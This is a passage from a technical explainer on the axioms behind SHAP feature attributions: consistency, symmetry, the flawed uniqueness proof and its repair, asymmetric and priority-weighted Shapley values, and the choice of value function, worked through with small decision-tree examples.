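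His counterexample has three features and the simplified input $x' = (1,1,0)$. The value function is 0 when all features are off, 2 when exactly the first two are on, and 1 in every other case. The base value is 0 and the prediction is 2, so the attributions should add up to 2. The table shows how the first feature's attribution is calculated with the weights from the 2017 formula and from van Batenburg's corrected formula.

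| Coalition $S$ | $v(S) - v(S \setminus \{1\})$ | 2017 weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Attribution | | 1/2 | 1 |

The second feature has the same numbers and the third gets zero. The 2017 formula therefore gives a total of 1, and the corrected one gives 2.

The 2017 formula contains two mistakes. First, it uses the weight for a coalition that feature $i$ is about to join, but $S$ already includes $i$. Even when every feature is present, the term for the full set contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Correcting this mistake alone would swap the 1/6 and the 1/3 in the table and leave the attribution at 1/2. Second, $M$ counts all three features when only two are present. Half of the total weight then belongs to coalitions that include the third feature, and the sum leaves those coalitions out.

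Van Batenburg's correction is to count only the features present. With $m = |P|$, the attribution of a present feature becomes

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P,\; i \in S} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(m-|S|)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr],$$

and absent features get zero.

Symmetry causes a separate problem because Lundberg and Lee did not specify whether it applies to all features or only those present. Van Batenburg first applied it to all features, to match their definition of consistency. On that reading, no explanation can satisfy symmetry, missingness and local accuracy together. His proof uses two features and the input $x' = (1,0)$. The value function is 0 with both features off, 1 with either one on and 2 with both on. Missingness requires the second feature, which is absent, to get 0. The two features make identical contributions, so symmetry requires the first to get 0 as well.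 But the prediction is 1 and the base value is 0, so local accuracy requires the first feature to get 1.

The contradiction arises only if switching on the absent feature has some effect, so it can't arise in the film-review model, where the switch for an absent word does nothing. But using the wrong number of features in the formula would distort the attributions there too.

Consistency does not imply symmetry in this unrestricted form, although Lundberg and Lee believed it did. If it did, no explanation could satisfy their three properties for every input.

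Van Batenburg therefore restricts symmetry to present features, both in the pairs compared and in the coalitions used to compare them. In the two-feature example, the first feature then has no other feature to be compared with, and it gets its attribution of 1. He restricts consistency in the same way. The 2017 version compares a feature's contributions in two models across all coalitions, including those that contain absent features. Under that version, two models could give the same outputs for every combination of present features and still get different attributions, because their outputs differ when an absent feature is on. Restricted consistency requires their attributions to be the same.

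Because the attributions depend only on how the model behaves with the present features, he can treat those features as the players of a game in which a coalition $S$ is worth $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$. Young's theorem then determines their shares, and every other feature gets zero by missingness. This proves that only the corrected formula satisfies local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency.

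When every feature is present, $P$ is the full set, so the restrictions have no effect and the corrected formula is the ordinary Shapley value. The number of players matters for inputs like those in *DynSHAP*. If a patient's record has room for 40 feature-period pairs but only 25 have measurements, the weights must be those of a 25-player game.

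## Consistency: a feature that matters more must not get less credit

Local accuracy and missingness each concern the explanation of one model. Consistency compares the explanations of two models for the same input. If a feature contributes at least as much in the second model as in the first, whichever other features are known, its attribution must not be lower in the second. With $v$ and $v'$ as the value functions of the models $f$ and $f'$ for the input $x$, the condition is

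$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \ \ge\ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \ \text{ for every } S \not\ni i \implies \phi_i(f', x) \ge \phi_i(f, x).$$

The words "for every" make this a narrow requirement. A feature has two marginal contributions in a two-feature model and 512 in a ten-feature model. If even one of them falls, consistency doesn't prevent the feature's credit from falling too.

SHAP values satisfy the consistency condition because each one is a weighted average of a feature's marginal contributions, and the weights are positive and the same for every model. If none of the contributions falls, their average can't fall either.

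Game theorists call this property strong monotonicity, after Young's 1985 paper. In *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023), Basteck and Huettner interpret it as an incentive to work towards the common goal, since players are never penalised for contributing more. The people who build models also have incentives. Basteck and Huettner imagine a drug company that wants its treatments to look important in a model of patients' health. They prove that the company cannot raise the treatments' combined Shapley value by shifting worth from one treatment feature to another, as long as the group's worth and the contributions of all other features stay the same. The result doesn't cover changes to those other contributions. In their advertising example, crediting email with 12 more points when it is used alone, and changing nothing else, raises the joint share of email and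 search ads by 2 at the expense of display ads.

### Ten extra points for cough

Lundberg and Lee illustrated consistency with a pair of small decision trees in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017). The first is Model A, which outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else. Model B gives the same outputs plus 10 whenever the patient has a cough. For the patient with both symptoms, the value functions are:

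| Known features | $v(S)$ in Model A | $v(S)$ in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 25 |
| fever | 40 | 45 |
| cough | 40 | 50 |
| fever and cough | 80 | 90 |

Cough's two contributions rise from 20 and 40 in Model A to 25 and 45 in Model B, so under consistency its attribution must not decrease. Its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. The increase is 5 instead of 10 because half of all patients have a cough, so the other 5 points go into the base value.

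Fever adds 20 or 40 in both models. When a feature's contributions stay the same, the consistency condition holds in both directions, so its attribution must also stay the same. SHAP gives fever 30 in both models, and the attributions in Model B add up to 25 + 30 + 35 = 90.

This second consequence excludes some simple rules, such as always dividing the gap between the prediction and the base value equally. Under that rule, each symptom would get 30 in Model A and 32.5 in Model B, so fever would gain 2.5 points from a change that concerned only cough. Basteck and Huettner regard independence from other players as a strong demand. They show that a weaker version, which applies only if the worth of the whole group also stays the same, can still single out the Shapley value when combined with suitable other axioms.

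### Following the tree's own order

In a 2014 blog post, Ando Saabas described a quick way to explain a tree's prediction, and XGBoost, a popular package for boosted trees, adopted it. The method starts at the top of the tree with the average output for all training samples. It then follows the input down the tree and credits the feature used at each split with the resulting change in the average output.

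The tree for Model A splits on fever first, whereas the tree for Model B splits on cough first.

| Model | Average output along the path | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 → 40 → 80 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 25 → 50 → 90 | 40 | 25 |

Cough matters more in Model B than in Model A, yet its credit falls from 40 to 25. Fever's credit doubles from 20 to 40, although its contributions are the same in both models. Both changes violate consistency. The credits still add up to the correct totals, 60 in Model A and 65 in Model B.

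The Saabas method is inconsistent because its order of features depends on the tree, so a change in the model can also change the order. Lundberg and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the method's use of a single order, which is not quite right. A rule that always takes fever first, in every model, also uses a single order, but it would give cough 40 in Model A and 45 in Model B, as consistency requires.

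We should expect the change of order in this example, because ordinary tree-building software tends to choose the most useful split first. In Model B, splitting on cough first reduces the mean squared error by 625, while splitting on fever first would reduce it by only 400. Cough moves to the top of the tree because it has become more important, and this move reduces its credit.

### Gain and split count

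Gain and split count, two common importance scores for whole models, have the same weakness. Gain is the total reduction in error from all splits on a feature, and split count is the number of those splits. To calculate both scores for Models A and B, Lundberg and colleagues assumed that the same number of data points reach each of a tree's four leaves and that the model predicts every point perfectly.

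Under these assumptions, predicting the average of 20 for everyone in Model A gives a mean squared error of 1,200. The split on fever removes 400 of this, and the split on cough removes the remaining 800. In Model B, the initial error is 1,425. This model splits on cough first, which removes 625, and the split on fever removes the remaining 800.

| Score | Fever in A | Fever in B | Cough in A | Cough in B |
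|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each tree has one split at the top and two below it, which gives the split counts. One of the lower splits in each tree appears to separate two outputs of 0. Lundberg and colleagues explain that they rounded the outputs and that tiny differences between them kept the split in place.

Permutation importance passes this test. It measures how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles one feature's values among the data points. Shuffling cough produces an expected squared error of 1,600 in Model A and 2,050 in Model B, while shuffling fever produces 1,600 in both. The order of the splits does not affect the result because the calculation uses only the model's outputs.

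Gain and split count also favour features with many distinct values, according to *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees*. This bias is unrelated to the order of splits. Income, for example, can be split in many places, but a yes-or-no symptom can be split in only one.

### Trees that require every symptom

The bias against features near the top gets worse as trees get deeper. For example, a tree might output 320 if a patient has all five symptoms and 0 otherwise, where the symptoms are independent and each affects half of all patients. The base value is then 10. Each confirmed symptom doubles the expected output, from 10 to 20, 40, 80, 160 and finally 320.

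| Position of the symptom in the tree | Saabas | Gain | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 10 | 100 | 62 |
| second | 20 | 200 | 62 |
| third | 40 | 400 | 62 |
| fourth | 80 | 800 | 62 |
| fifth | 160 | 1,600 | 62 |

All five symptoms play the same role in the model, and reordering the splits would not change any prediction. Yet the last symptom gets 16 times as much credit as the first under both Saabas and gain. Lundberg and colleagues found the same pattern for Saabas values in trees of this kind. They consider it particularly troubling because the features near the top of a tree are likely to be the most important.

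Averaging over many trees reduces the problem if the trees use different orders. For Model A, half of the trees could split on fever first and half on cough first, and each symptom's credit would average 30. Lundberg and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no features, Saabas values equal SHAP values in the limit of infinitely many fully grown trees with randomly chosen splits. In their benchmarks, Saabas values also get closer to SHAP values as the number of trees grows. But real ensembles are finite, and their algorithms choose splits based on how useful they are, so some orders are much more common than others.

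### Comparing two features in the same model

Most people who look at SHAP values want to know which feature mattered more in a single model. Lundberg and colleagues argue that consistency is critical for this because it "makes comparisons among feature importance values meaningful". They cite Model B, where cough contributes more than fever to every coalition, but Saabas gives cough 25 points and fever 40.

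However, their definition of consistency compares one feature with itself across two models, so it does not by itself prevent such a ranking. The rule that always considers fever first satisfies both consistency and local accuracy, yet it can give less credit to the feature that contributes more. If the extra 10 points in Model B were for fever instead of cough, fever would add 25 points when considered first and 45 when considered second, while cough would add 20 or 40. The rule would then give 25 points to fever and 40 to cough, even though fever contributes more.

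The comparison requires a different condition, which game theorists call desirability. As Béal, Rémila and Solal (2017) define it in *Coalitional desirability and the equal division value*, a player whose contributions to coalitions are at least as large as another's must receive at least as large a share. Michael Maschler and Bezalel Peleg introduced the condition in 1966. Desirability implies symmetry, since two players with identical contributions must each get at least as much as the other.

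Consistency and symmetry together imply desirability. We can see why by comparing Model B with an intermediate model that adds 5 points for each symptom instead of 10 for cough.

| Model | Fever's contributions | Cough's contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 20 and 40 | 25 and 45 |
| Intermediate model | 22.5 and 42.5 | 22.5 and 42.5 |

Cough contributes more in Model B than in the intermediate model, so by consistency its attribution in Model B is at least as high. Fever contributes less in Model B, so its attribution there is no higher than in the intermediate model. The two symptoms get equal attributions in the intermediate model by symmetry, so cough gets at least as much as fever in Model B. The same argument works for any two features $i$ and $j$ if we replace $v(S \cup \{i\})$ and $v(S \cup \{j\})$ with their average for every coalition $S$ that contains neither.

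Consistency is also not necessary for a ranking that respects desirability. Equal division gives every feature the same amount, so it never gives a less important feature more than a more important one. Yet it violates consistency, as fever's extra 2.5 points showed. Equal division is useless as a ranking, but it shows that consistency, which compares a feature across models, and desirability, which compares features within a model, are separate requirements.

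The guarantee for pairs of features does not extend to groups, which matters to analysts who add up the SHAP values of related columns. Béal and colleagues prove that with three or more players, no rule that divides the full amount can always give the larger total to the group that contributes more. Suppose any one of three features is worth 2 on its own, any two are worth 1 together, and all three are worth 3. By symmetry, each feature gets 1. Two of the features therefore get 2 together while the third gets 1, even though the third is worth 2 on its own and the other two are worth 1 together.

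### Contributions that rise in some coalitions and fall in others

Model B was an easy case because both of cough's contributions rose. Suppose instead that we replace Model A with a model that adds 60 points for each symptom. Cough now adds 30 whether or not fever is known, so its contribution has risen from 20 when it comes first and fallen from 40 when it comes second.

Cough now adds more on its own but less to everything else, so whether it has become more important depends on which contribution you look at. Consistency therefore allows its credit to rise, fall or stay the same. SHAP gives cough 30 in both models because it weights the two contributions equally and the changes cancel out.

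Mixed changes are probably common in practice, because retraining a model tends to alter many of its outputs at once. With ten features, each feature has 512 contributions, and the consistency property doesn't apply if even one of them falls while the others rise. If a feature's SHAP value rises after retraining, its weighted average contribution has risen, but some individual contributions may have fallen.

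The same applies to two features within one model. If one adds more on its own and the other adds more in combination with other features, desirability does not rank them. Their SHAP values still rank them, but the order depends on the Shapley weights, which are highest for the smallest and largest coalitions.

### The user studies

Lundberg and his co-authors also appealed to human intuition. Their papers report four studies in which participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk divided credit for the output of a simple model or story.

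| Year | People | What they divided | SHAP's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 | a sickness score of 2 for a patient with fever and cough | 1 and 1 |
| 2017 | 52 | 5 dollars earned by three men | 3, 2 and 0 |
| 2018 | 34 | the 60-point rise in Model A | 30 and 30 |
| 2019 | 33 | sickness scores in 12 scenarios | an equal split, or everything to one symptom |

In the first study, the sickness score was 5 for a patient with only one of the two symptoms, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. Starting from 0, whichever symptom comes first adds 5 and the other then subtracts 3, so each symptom gets 1 when averaged over the two orders. Lundberg and Lee report that the human answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods they tested. They show only the most common explanation for each 2017 study, so we cannot tell from their results how many people disagreed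 with it.

The two symptoms in that study are interchangeable, as they are in Model A, so again people can choose an even split without having a view on averaging over orders. Of the three answers Lundberg and colleagues describe from the 2018 study of Model A, the least popular was the Saabas pattern, which gives more credit to cough.

The 2019 study looks much broader, with four models and three patients for each. Fever and cough added 2 points each in every model, and three of the models also had a non-linear effect. In the AND model, having both symptoms added another 6 points. A third symptom, headache, never affected the score. Lundberg and colleagues took the participants' consensus in each scenario as the correct answer and found that all the methods based on Shapley values agreed with it almost perfectly. Saabas values differed significantly from the consensus in several of the non-linear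 cases.

But the choice of patients made the questions easy. All of them had a headache, and they differed only in the other symptoms:

- The patient with neither fever nor cough had a score of 0 in all four models, which left nothing to divide.
- The patient with cough but no fever had only one symptom that could have raised the score, so cough got all the credit.
- The patient with both had two interchangeable symptoms, which shared the score equally. In the AND model each got 5 of the 10 points.

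Local accuracy, null effects and symmetry are enough to determine all 12 answers if we measure the scores against a healthy person with no symptoms. The participants' agreement is evidence that people accept those three principles in simple cases, and it counts against Saabas, which can treat interchangeable symptoms differently. But it doesn't show whether people prefer SHAP's averaging over feature orders to other rules that satisfy the same principles.

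Only the story of the three men has unequal non-zero shares, and even in that story a simpler rule gives almost the same result. Dividing the 5 dollars in proportion to the men's 5, 4 and 0 correct answers would give the first two men 2.78 and 2.22 dollars, which round to SHAP's 3 and 2. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 would distinguish the two rules more clearly, because the first two men would get 4.50 and 0.50 dollars under the Shapley value but 4.17 and 0.83 under the proportional rule.

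None of the studies tested consistency, because none asked people how a feature's credit should change when the model changes. A direct test would show participants both Model A and Model B, but it would still involve only two symptoms. Lundberg and colleagues used such small trees because people cannot easily explain complex models. With hundreds of features, people have no agreed attributions to compare with SHAP's.

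## Do the three properties leave only one answer?

Because people don't agree on the correct attributions for large models, the case for SHAP rests mainly on a theorem. Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper states that, for a given model, input and mapping $h_x$, only one additive explanation satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and its attributions are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee concluded that any additive method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency, since the methods they had unified satisfied missingness.

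Lundberg and Lee relied on Young's 1985 theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies symmetry and the game-theoretic versions of local accuracy and consistency. They argued in their supplement that symmetry was redundant because consistency implies it. That argument is wrong, and without symmetry many other explanations satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency.

### Constants that cancel out

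One way to build such an explanation is to add a fixed amount $c_i$ to each SHAP value:

$$\psi_i = \phi_i + c_i, \qquad \sum_i c_i = 0.$$

The amounts have to be the same for every model. Suppose we add 10 points to fever and subtract 10 from cough.

| Model | Attributions | Fever | Cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SHAP | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A | shifted | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| B | SHAP | 30 | 35 | 65 |
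| B | shifted | 40 | 25 | 65 |

The shifts cancel, so local accuracy holds. Missingness in its 2017 form doesn't constrain the attributions here, because the patient has no features marked absent. Consistency also holds, because it compares a feature's attributions in two models and the same constant appears in both. Cough still gains 5 points between Model A and Model B, and fever still gains none.

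Null effects, the 2019 version of missingness, does exclude these explanations. If a model gives every patient the same score, neither symptom contributes anything, yet these explanations would give fever 10 points and cough −10. In game theory, Khmelnitskaya (1999) uses the same device in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, adding $(n-1)/n$ to one player's share and subtracting $1/n$ from everyone else's to show that the null-player rule does not follow from efficiency and monotonicity.

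### Crediting features in one fixed order

The theorem still fails after switching to null effects, as a counterexample from van Batenburg shows. It has two features, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(1) = v(2) = 1$ and $v(12) = 3$, where $v(12)$ is the value of the coalition of both. A rule that always credits feature 2 first gives 1 to feature 2 and the remaining 2 to feature 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1.5.

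This rule, like the one that always considers fever first, satisfies local accuracy and consistency. It also satisfies null effects, because a feature that adds nothing to any coalition adds nothing in this order. But it violates symmetry, because features 1 and 2 make identical contributions and get different values, 2 and 1.

Aaron Fisher, in the comment *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, extends the counterexample to any weighting of the orders. Let $w(O)$ be the weight on order $O$, with no negative weights and a total of 1. Then

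$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{O} w(O)\,\bigl[ v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O) \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)) \bigr]$$

satisfies local accuracy and consistency, because each single order does and averaging preserves both. SHAP is the special case in which every order has weight $1/M!$. In van Batenburg's example, putting a weight of $p$ on the order that starts with feature 1 gives attributions of $2 - p$ and $1 + p$. Every split from (2, 1) to (1, 2) is therefore compatible with the three properties.

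### The faulty step

Fisher and van Batenburg independently trace the error to the step in the supplement that leads to equation 9. There, Lundberg and Lee consider two features with identical contributions and claim that swapping them gives the result they need.

But consistency only compares attributions for the same feature in two models, so it can't relate feature 1 to feature 2. To do that, we have to assume that swapping two features' labels also swaps their attributions, which game theorists call anonymity. In the example with $v(1) = v(2) = 1$, swapping the features leaves the value function unchanged, so consistency alone implies only that feature 1's attribution is at least as large as itself.

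Fisher notes that anonymity is a stronger condition than symmetry in general, but Van Batenburg proves that the two are equivalent for any rule that satisfies strong monotonicity. The supplement therefore assumed, in effect, the property it was meant to derive.

### The repaired theorem for two features

Once we add symmetry to the list, uniqueness does follow, and with two features the proof takes only a few lines. Subtract the base value so that $v(\varnothing) = 0$. Feature 1 has two marginal contributions, $v(1)$ when it comes first and $v(12) - v(2)$ when it comes second. Now construct a second game $u$ in which feature 1 makes the same two contributions but the features are interchangeable:

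$$u(1) = u(2) = v(1), \qquad u(12) = v(1) + v(12) - v(2).$$

By symmetry the features get equal attributions in $u$, and by local accuracy these add up to $u(12)$. Feature 1 therefore gets half of $u(12)$. Its contributions are the same in $v$ as in $u$, so consistency applies in both directions and its attribution must be the same too:

$$\phi_1 = \frac{v(1) + v(12) - v(2)}{2}.$$

This is the average of its two contributions, which is its Shapley value. Local accuracy then gives feature 2 the rest.

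In Model B, for example, cough adds 25 points when it comes first and 45 when it comes second. In the interchangeable game, either symptom alone is worth 25 and both together are worth 70, so each gets 35. Cough must also get 35 in Model B, which leaves 30 of the 65 points for fever.

The proof doesn't use the null effects condition, because the other conditions imply it. In a constant model, whose output never changes, symmetry and local accuracy give every feature a value of zero. A feature with no effect in another model makes the same contributions there as in the constant model, so consistency gives it zero too. When every feature is present, the repaired theorem therefore needs only local accuracy, symmetry and consistency.

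### Young's general proof

For more features, Young wrote each game as a sum of simple games, as in the argument for Shapley's axioms. Each simple game has a nonzero value only if every member of a particular group is present. His proof is by induction on the number of simple games in the sum.

If the sum contains no simple games, every coalition is worth zero, and each feature gets zero by symmetry and local accuracy. Otherwise, suppose we have already proved the theorem for all shorter sums. If a feature is missing from at least one of the groups, we can delete every simple game whose group does not include it. This changes none of the feature's marginal contributions, so by consistency its attribution stays the same. The sum is now shorter, so by assumption the attribution must be the Shapley value.

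That leaves the features that belong to every group. A coalition that lacks any one of them has a value of zero, so these features are interchangeable and get equal attributions. Local accuracy fixes the sum of their attributions, because we already know what all the other features get.

Model A, as before, breaks down into 20 points for fever, 20 for cough and 20 for having both. To find fever's attribution, we first delete the 20 points for cough, which leaves a shorter game worth 40 points. To find cough's attribution in that game, we delete the 20 points for fever, because they don't depend on cough. Only the 20 points for having both remain, and the two symptoms share them equally. Cough therefore gets 10 points in the shorter game, and fever gets the other 30. Fever's contributions are the same in the shorter game as in Model A, so it gets 30 points in Model A too.

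This argument works only if the rule covers many games, including artificial ones no one would want to explain. If the properties had to hold for just one model, consistency would have no second model to compare it with, and many attributions would be possible. It therefore matters how large the class of games is. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) gives a new proof of Young's result and uses it to show that the result also holds on several well-known smaller classes. Shapley's original axioms are less robust. They single out his value on monotone games, where an extra player never makes a coalition worth less, but not on the class of games where an extra player always makes it worth more.

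### What remains without symmetry

Fisher left open whether the weightings of orders are the only explanations that satisfy the conditions of Theorem 1. They are not, because explanations with constants that cancel out also satisfy the conditions, and these can give fever 10 points when its contributions are all zero, which no weighting can do. Other rules remain even when null effects is added as a condition.

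Khmelnitskaya describes such a rule for two players. Feature 1 gets the smaller of its two marginal contributions, and feature 2 gets the larger of its two. These values always add up to $v(12)$, and neither can fall when that feature's contributions rise. The table applies the rule to two games in which each feature alone is worth 1.

| $v(12)$ | Each feature's contribution, first and second | Feature 1 gets | Feature 2 gets |
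|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first game, feature 1 gets what it adds when it comes first. In the second, it gets what it adds when it comes second. No fixed weighting of the two orders produces both results.

Khmelnitskaya thought that such rules existed only for two players. Her main theorem stated that, with three or more players, if each player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions, then only weightings of orders satisfy efficiency, monotonicity and the null-player rule. In an erratum, Khmelnitskaya (2009) withdrew the theorem because one of the original paper's examples refutes it.

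The example adds players in a fixed order, except that the last two can arrive either way round. The weight on one of these two orders is

$$r = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(I),$$

where $I$ is how much more the last two players add together than separately, given that everyone else is already present. With two features, $I$ is $v(12) - v(1) - v(2)$, so $r$ is 3/4 in the first game of the table and 1/4 in the second. Khmelnitskaya had originally presented the rule as one whose shares depend on more than the player's own contributions. But $I$ is just the difference between two of those contributions, for either player, so the rule meets all the conditions of the theorem without being a fixed weighting.

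Linearity rules out both examples. It requires that the attributions for a weighted sum of models be the same weighted sum of their attributions, which cannot hold if the weights on orders change from game to game. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, examined what each of Shapley's axioms contributes. As *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) states it, his result is that a rule satisfies efficiency, linearity, the null-player rule and monotonicity if and only if it is a weighting of orders. Monotonicity here means that nobody gets a negative share in a game where adding players never reduces a coalition's worth. Consistency and null effects together imply monotonicity, as we can see by comparing such a game with one in which every coalition is worth zero. So without symmetry, local accuracy, null effects, consistency and linearity allow any weighting of the orders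 and no other rule.

Two features are enough to see where the orders come from. Linearity and null effects make each attribution a weighted sum of the feature's marginal contributions:

$$\phi_1 = a\,v(1) + b\,[v(12) - v(2)], \qquad \phi_2 = c\,v(2) + d\,[v(12) - v(1)].$$

For these to add up to $v(12)$ in every game, the terms in $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ must cancel, so $a = d$ and $b = c$. The total weight on $v(12)$ must also be 1, so $a + b = 1$. The weight on feature 1 coming first therefore equals the weight on feature 2 coming second, so $a$ and $b$ are weights on the two orders. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states the general version, which Weber also proved. If each player's weights on coalitions are non-negative and sum to 1, the weights satisfy efficiency exactly when they come from a weighting of orders.

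Without monotonicity, $a$ could be 2 and $b$ could be −1. In van Batenburg's example, feature 1 would then get 0 and feature 2 would get 3. Feature 1 would also lose credit if it contributed more when added second.

### Is symmetry wanted?

Symmetry and consistency together fix the weights on the orders for every model, even though symmetry itself applies only to features with identical contributions, which real models rarely have. Anyone with reason to prefer some orders to others must therefore reject symmetry.

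Fisher thinks doctors can have such a reason. To diagnose a broken arm, a doctor examines the patient for pain and swelling and takes an x-ray. The examination can greatly change the estimated probability of a fracture if it comes first, but may add nothing once the x-ray is available. In practice it almost always comes first. SHAP gives the reverse order equal weight, so it can understate how much doctors usually learn from examinations.

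Fisher gives numbers for a second hypothetical case, in which an analyst estimates the probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19. The estimate starts at 10% and reaches 98% when the analyst knows that the worker has no dry cough, has a fever and has tested positive on a nasal swab. Fever adds 10 percentage points if the analyst learns of it first, but only 3 if the analyst already knows the swab result and nothing else. The table gives the attributions in percentage points for all orders and for those in which the swab comes last.

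| Orders | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| all six, weighted equally | −3.3 | 7.2 | 84.2 |
| the two with the swab last | −5 | 10 | 83 |

Both rows add up to the 88-point rise, apart from rounding. The first row is based on the completed record of three facts and ignores the order in which they were learned, while the second shows how the estimate would change during a normal screening.

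Fisher also argues that symmetry has a better justification in game theory than in machine learning. If some players cost more to recruit, we can subtract that cost from the team's earnings and then ignore the order of recruitment. But we can't subtract the cost of an x-ray, which is in dollars, from a prediction, which is a probability. We can account for the cost only through the order of the measurements, with cheap ones first.

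### Causal order

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object to how symmetry treats redundant features. Suppose one feature fully determines another and, under a value function that accounts for correlations between features, knowing either or both raises the expected output by the same 10 points. Symmetry requires giving each feature 5 points. But if the first feature causes the second, we might want to give all 10 to the first.

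Asymmetric Shapley values allow this by weighting the orders unequally. Frye and colleagues distinguish two approaches. The distal approach uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects, and so favours root causes. The proximate approach puts effects before causes, and so favours immediate causes. In the redundant example, the distal approach gives the cause 10 and the effect 0, and the proximate approach does the opposite. Users don't need a complete causal graph. If they know only that age comes before education, they can exclude the orders that violate this and weight the rest equally. If they know nothing about the causal order, they weight all the orders equally, which gives ordinary Shapley values.

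Frye and colleagues tested the distal approach on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, and averaged the attributions over the dataset to divide the model's accuracy among the features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, at about 3% of the accuracy.

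This change occurs because sex helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, and when it comes first, it gets credit for the information it carries about all of them. It does not mean that the network relies more on sex than the ordinary values suggest. The asymmetric value shows how well sex alone predicts the model's output, so it is more useful for studying disparities between men and women than for finding out which columns the network uses.

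Frye and colleagues use a variant of the proximate approach to test for unfair discrimination. The test allows a sensitive attribute to affect the output only through certain accepted features, which they call resolving variables. In a hiring system, the ability to lift heavy weights might be one. If we put lifting ability before gender in every order, gender's attribution covers only what gender adds once we know how much the applicant can lift.

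When features are redundant, the first one gets the credit for the information they share. But when features work only in combination, the last one gets the credit for the combination. In Model A, for example, putting fever first gives fever 20 points and cough 40. Distal orders, which put causes first, can therefore favour effects over causes if the model depends on an interaction between them.

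### Priority weights

Causal knowledge excludes some orders but doesn't rank the others. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines such strict constraints with a weight $\lambda_i > 0$ for each feature, which makes the feature more or less likely to come late. The method is for valuing training data as well as explaining predictions. When valuing data, for example, copied data should come after the original, and data from an untrusted source should probably come late.

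The probability of a permitted order $O$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{M} \frac{\lambda_{O_t}\,|\max(S_t)|}{\sum_{k \in \max(S_t)} \lambda_k},$$

where $O_t$ is the feature in position $t$, $S_t$ is the set of the first $t$ features, and $\max(S_t)$ contains those features in $S_t$ that could come last among them without breaking a constraint. The factor $|\max(S_t)|$ counts these candidates. It ensures that equal weights make all the permitted orders equally likely.

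With two features and no constraints, the formula makes each feature's chance of coming last proportional to its weight. If the weights are 1 and 3, feature 2 comes last three-quarters of the time. In the redundant example, with 10 points to divide, feature 1 then gets 7.5 and feature 2 gets 2.5. But in van Batenburg's example they get 1.25 and 1.75, so the feature with the larger weight gains. Lee and colleagues make this point more generally. A larger weight means that a feature's contribution is measured when more of the other features are already known, which does not directly lower the feature's share.

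They repeated the census experiment with two sets of constraints. One was Frye and colleagues' division into four early and eight late features. The other was a more detailed graph, partly suggested by an AI system, in which education, for example, comes before occupation. The attributions changed noticeably, although the model and the value function were the same.

Lee and colleagues then varied one feature's weight at a time, from 1/256 to 256. Delaying age, sex or race lowered that feature's attribution, while delaying native country, relationship or occupation raised it. The attributions for marital status and capital loss hardly changed. They also added and removed single constraints in the detailed graph. Most of these changes shifted the attributions by less than 5% overall, but a few had much larger effects. An analyst can use such tests to find which causal assumptions need careful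 checking.

### The case for equal weights

These experiments are also an argument for symmetry. Whoever chooses the order can influence the answer, and in the census data that choice determines whether sex looks like a minor feature or the most important one. A company under investigation for discrimination would have a motive to choose the order that suits it. Weighting all orders equally removes this choice, though not the choice of value function, and lets analysts who disagree about causes calculate the same attributions.

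They also fit the way most models work. A trained network or an ensemble of trees receives the whole input at once, unlike a doctor, who learns facts one by one, so the order in which someone collected the data doesn't affect the calculation. Frye and colleagues mention earlier researchers who took this view. Those researchers treated the path from the features through the model's inputs to its output as the causal process to explain, and found ordinary Shapley values sufficient.

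Fisher accepts equal weights as a reasonable default when an analyst has no outside knowledge, and for debugging, where the analyst can compare them with unequal weights and with other methods such as permutation importance. Dropping symmetry also means losing desirability, the guarantee that a feature gets at least as much credit as any feature that contributes less to every coalition.

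## What it means for a feature to be absent

Weighting all orders equally determines how to combine a feature's marginal contributions, but not their size. Each contribution is a difference between two values of $v$, and all the properties so far take $v$ as given. Two analysts who define $v$ differently can get different attributions that satisfy the same properties, and both can call them SHAP values. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a machine-learning model is not a cooperative game by default. The model needs a value for every feature, so someone has to decide what to use in place of an absent one.

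### Three value functions

Write $x_S$ for the known features, fixed at their values in the input $x$, and $\bar S$ for the set of absent features. The simplest option is to take the absent values from a single baseline input $r$:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}).$$

The interventional value function replaces the single baseline with an average over background data, regardless of the known features:

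$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The conditional value function averages only over inputs that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

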